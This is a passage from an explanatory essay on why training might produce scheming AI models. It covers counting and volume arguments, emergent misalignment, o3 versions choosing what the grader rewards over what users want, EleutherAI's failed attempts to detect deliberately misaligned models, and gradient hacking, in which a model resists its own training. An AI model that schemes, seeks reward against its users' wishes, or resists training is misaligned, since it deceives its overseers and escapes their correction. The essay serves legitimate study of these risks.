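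That is convincing if simplicity helps by freeing parameters for other uses, which is the reason Carlsmith finds most plausible. It is less convincing if training samples solutions by volume. In that case, a solution that is simpler by fifty bits is 2^50, or about 10^15, times more likely to be found, however many other parameters the model has.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) develops a related worry from singular learning theory. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so training might favour a simpler and possibly dangerous alternative even if the data fully specify the right behaviour. The earlier formula for weighing fit against volume, NL₀ + λ ln N, shows how this could happen. Suppose a shortcut fails only in rare cases, so it raises the average loss by one millionth, while the intended behaviour has 100 more constrained directions. The formula then favours the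 shortcut until there are about a billion training examples.

Even that remedy fails for a perfect schemer. Its training loss is the same as the intended model's, so adding examples of the same kind only strengthens the preference for whichever model has the lower learning coefficient, and nobody knows which one does.

### From volume to the outcome of training

Knowing the volumes would still not be enough, because the outcome of training depends on basins of attraction. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* distinguishes between high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, different training runs can end at very different models, so early events in a run may matter more than the final volumes. If it is low, runs end at similar models, and comparing the finished models is more informative.

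The result of training also depends on the starting point, and developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model, not a random draw. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a toy system that chooses from a fixed set of actions. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers made a second trait correlate with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative. If no action displayed the trait, it could not spread, however strong the correlation.

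Scheming models could therefore be common in parameter space and never arise, or be rare and spread quickly. But the toy system leaves out generalisation, which matters because a neural network may acquire a trait in one context from training in another.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats the count as one consideration among several. Models that seek reward for its own sake (reward-seekers), schemers, and models with a patchwork of narrower motives could all earn the highest reward. Counting favours schemers over reward-seekers, but reward-seekers are faster because they skip the reasoning about why reward is useful. A schemer that only pursues reward during training might also lose its original goal through disuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this route to deceptive alignment "very unlikely to plausible", depending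 on the model's inductive biases and how people deploy it.

Some researchers now study the outcome of training directly. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, as an alternative to qualitative arguments.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for solutions that behaved better with similar training performance. It fine-tuned one model on one such task with 29 learning schedules, and no run behaved better on the broad questions while having a similar or lower training loss. Better-behaved solutions may be rare near that model, or changing the schedule may be a poor way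 to reach them.

Results from one training run may not carry over to another. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning more often chose what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

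### Can local volume identify a misaligned model?

EleutherAI tested this in 2025. The idea was that a model doing complicated strategic reasoning might be easier to disrupt, so that small random changes to its weights would alter its behaviour more. Its local volume would then be smaller than an aligned model's.

The test used POSER, a benchmark that includes language models deliberately trained to be misaligned. EleutherAI estimated each model's local volume by changing its weights in 25 random directions. For comparison, the team repeated the original POSER method, which adds noise to one layer's activations instead of changing the weights.

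Strong noise inside the layer changed the misaligned models more than the aligned ones, as the original study had found. But changes to the weights affected the misaligned models slightly less on average, the opposite of what the team expected, and the measurement separated the two groups poorly in either direction. The two methods still disagreed when the team changed only the weights of that same layer.

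EleutherAI also tried to use local volume to find individual inputs on which a model behaves abnormally. It scored each method by the chance that the method would rank a random abnormal input above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating inputs with small volumes as suspicious scored 0.38. A more elaborate use of the same measurements scored 0.57, while the best method based on the model's internal values scored 0.76. After these results and the earlier failure to predict which networks would learn to generalise, EleutherAI had no plans to continue this line of research.

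This is good evidence against using local volume to detect misalignment in practice, at least in models like these. It has much less bearing on the counting argument, which concerns the total volume of all schemers rather than the region around one of them. The misaligned models were also deliberately trained to be misaligned, so their volumes can't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model. Measuring the total volumes would require checking the aims of each sampled network. The Wang–Landau experiments could sort networks by accuracy because a computer can check accuracy automatically, but no comparable test exists for hidden aims.

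### Could a model resist its own training?

A more extreme possibility is a model that acts to stop training from changing it, which researchers call gradient hacking. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that gradient descent is very unlikely to produce or keep such a model. Every step adjusts all the parameters at once, according to how each affects the loss. If one part of a network resists change in a way that raises the loss, training weakens that part and reduces its influence on the rest of the network. A lower loss later can't offset this, because each step depends only on the current slope.

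Conjecture suggests an exception for very flat regions, where the slope is so small that a resisting part might last for a whole training run. Flat regions also tend to have large volumes, so volume and slow training could both make the unwanted model more likely there. Better optimisers would make this exception less important because they would move through flat regions faster.

The argument rests partly on failed attempts to build small examples by hand, and it applies mainly to training on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect the data it later learns from, so it has another way to influence its training. An ordinary schemer has less need to resist training, because if it already behaves as training requires, it doesn't raise the loss, and the gradient puts little direct pressure on its aims.
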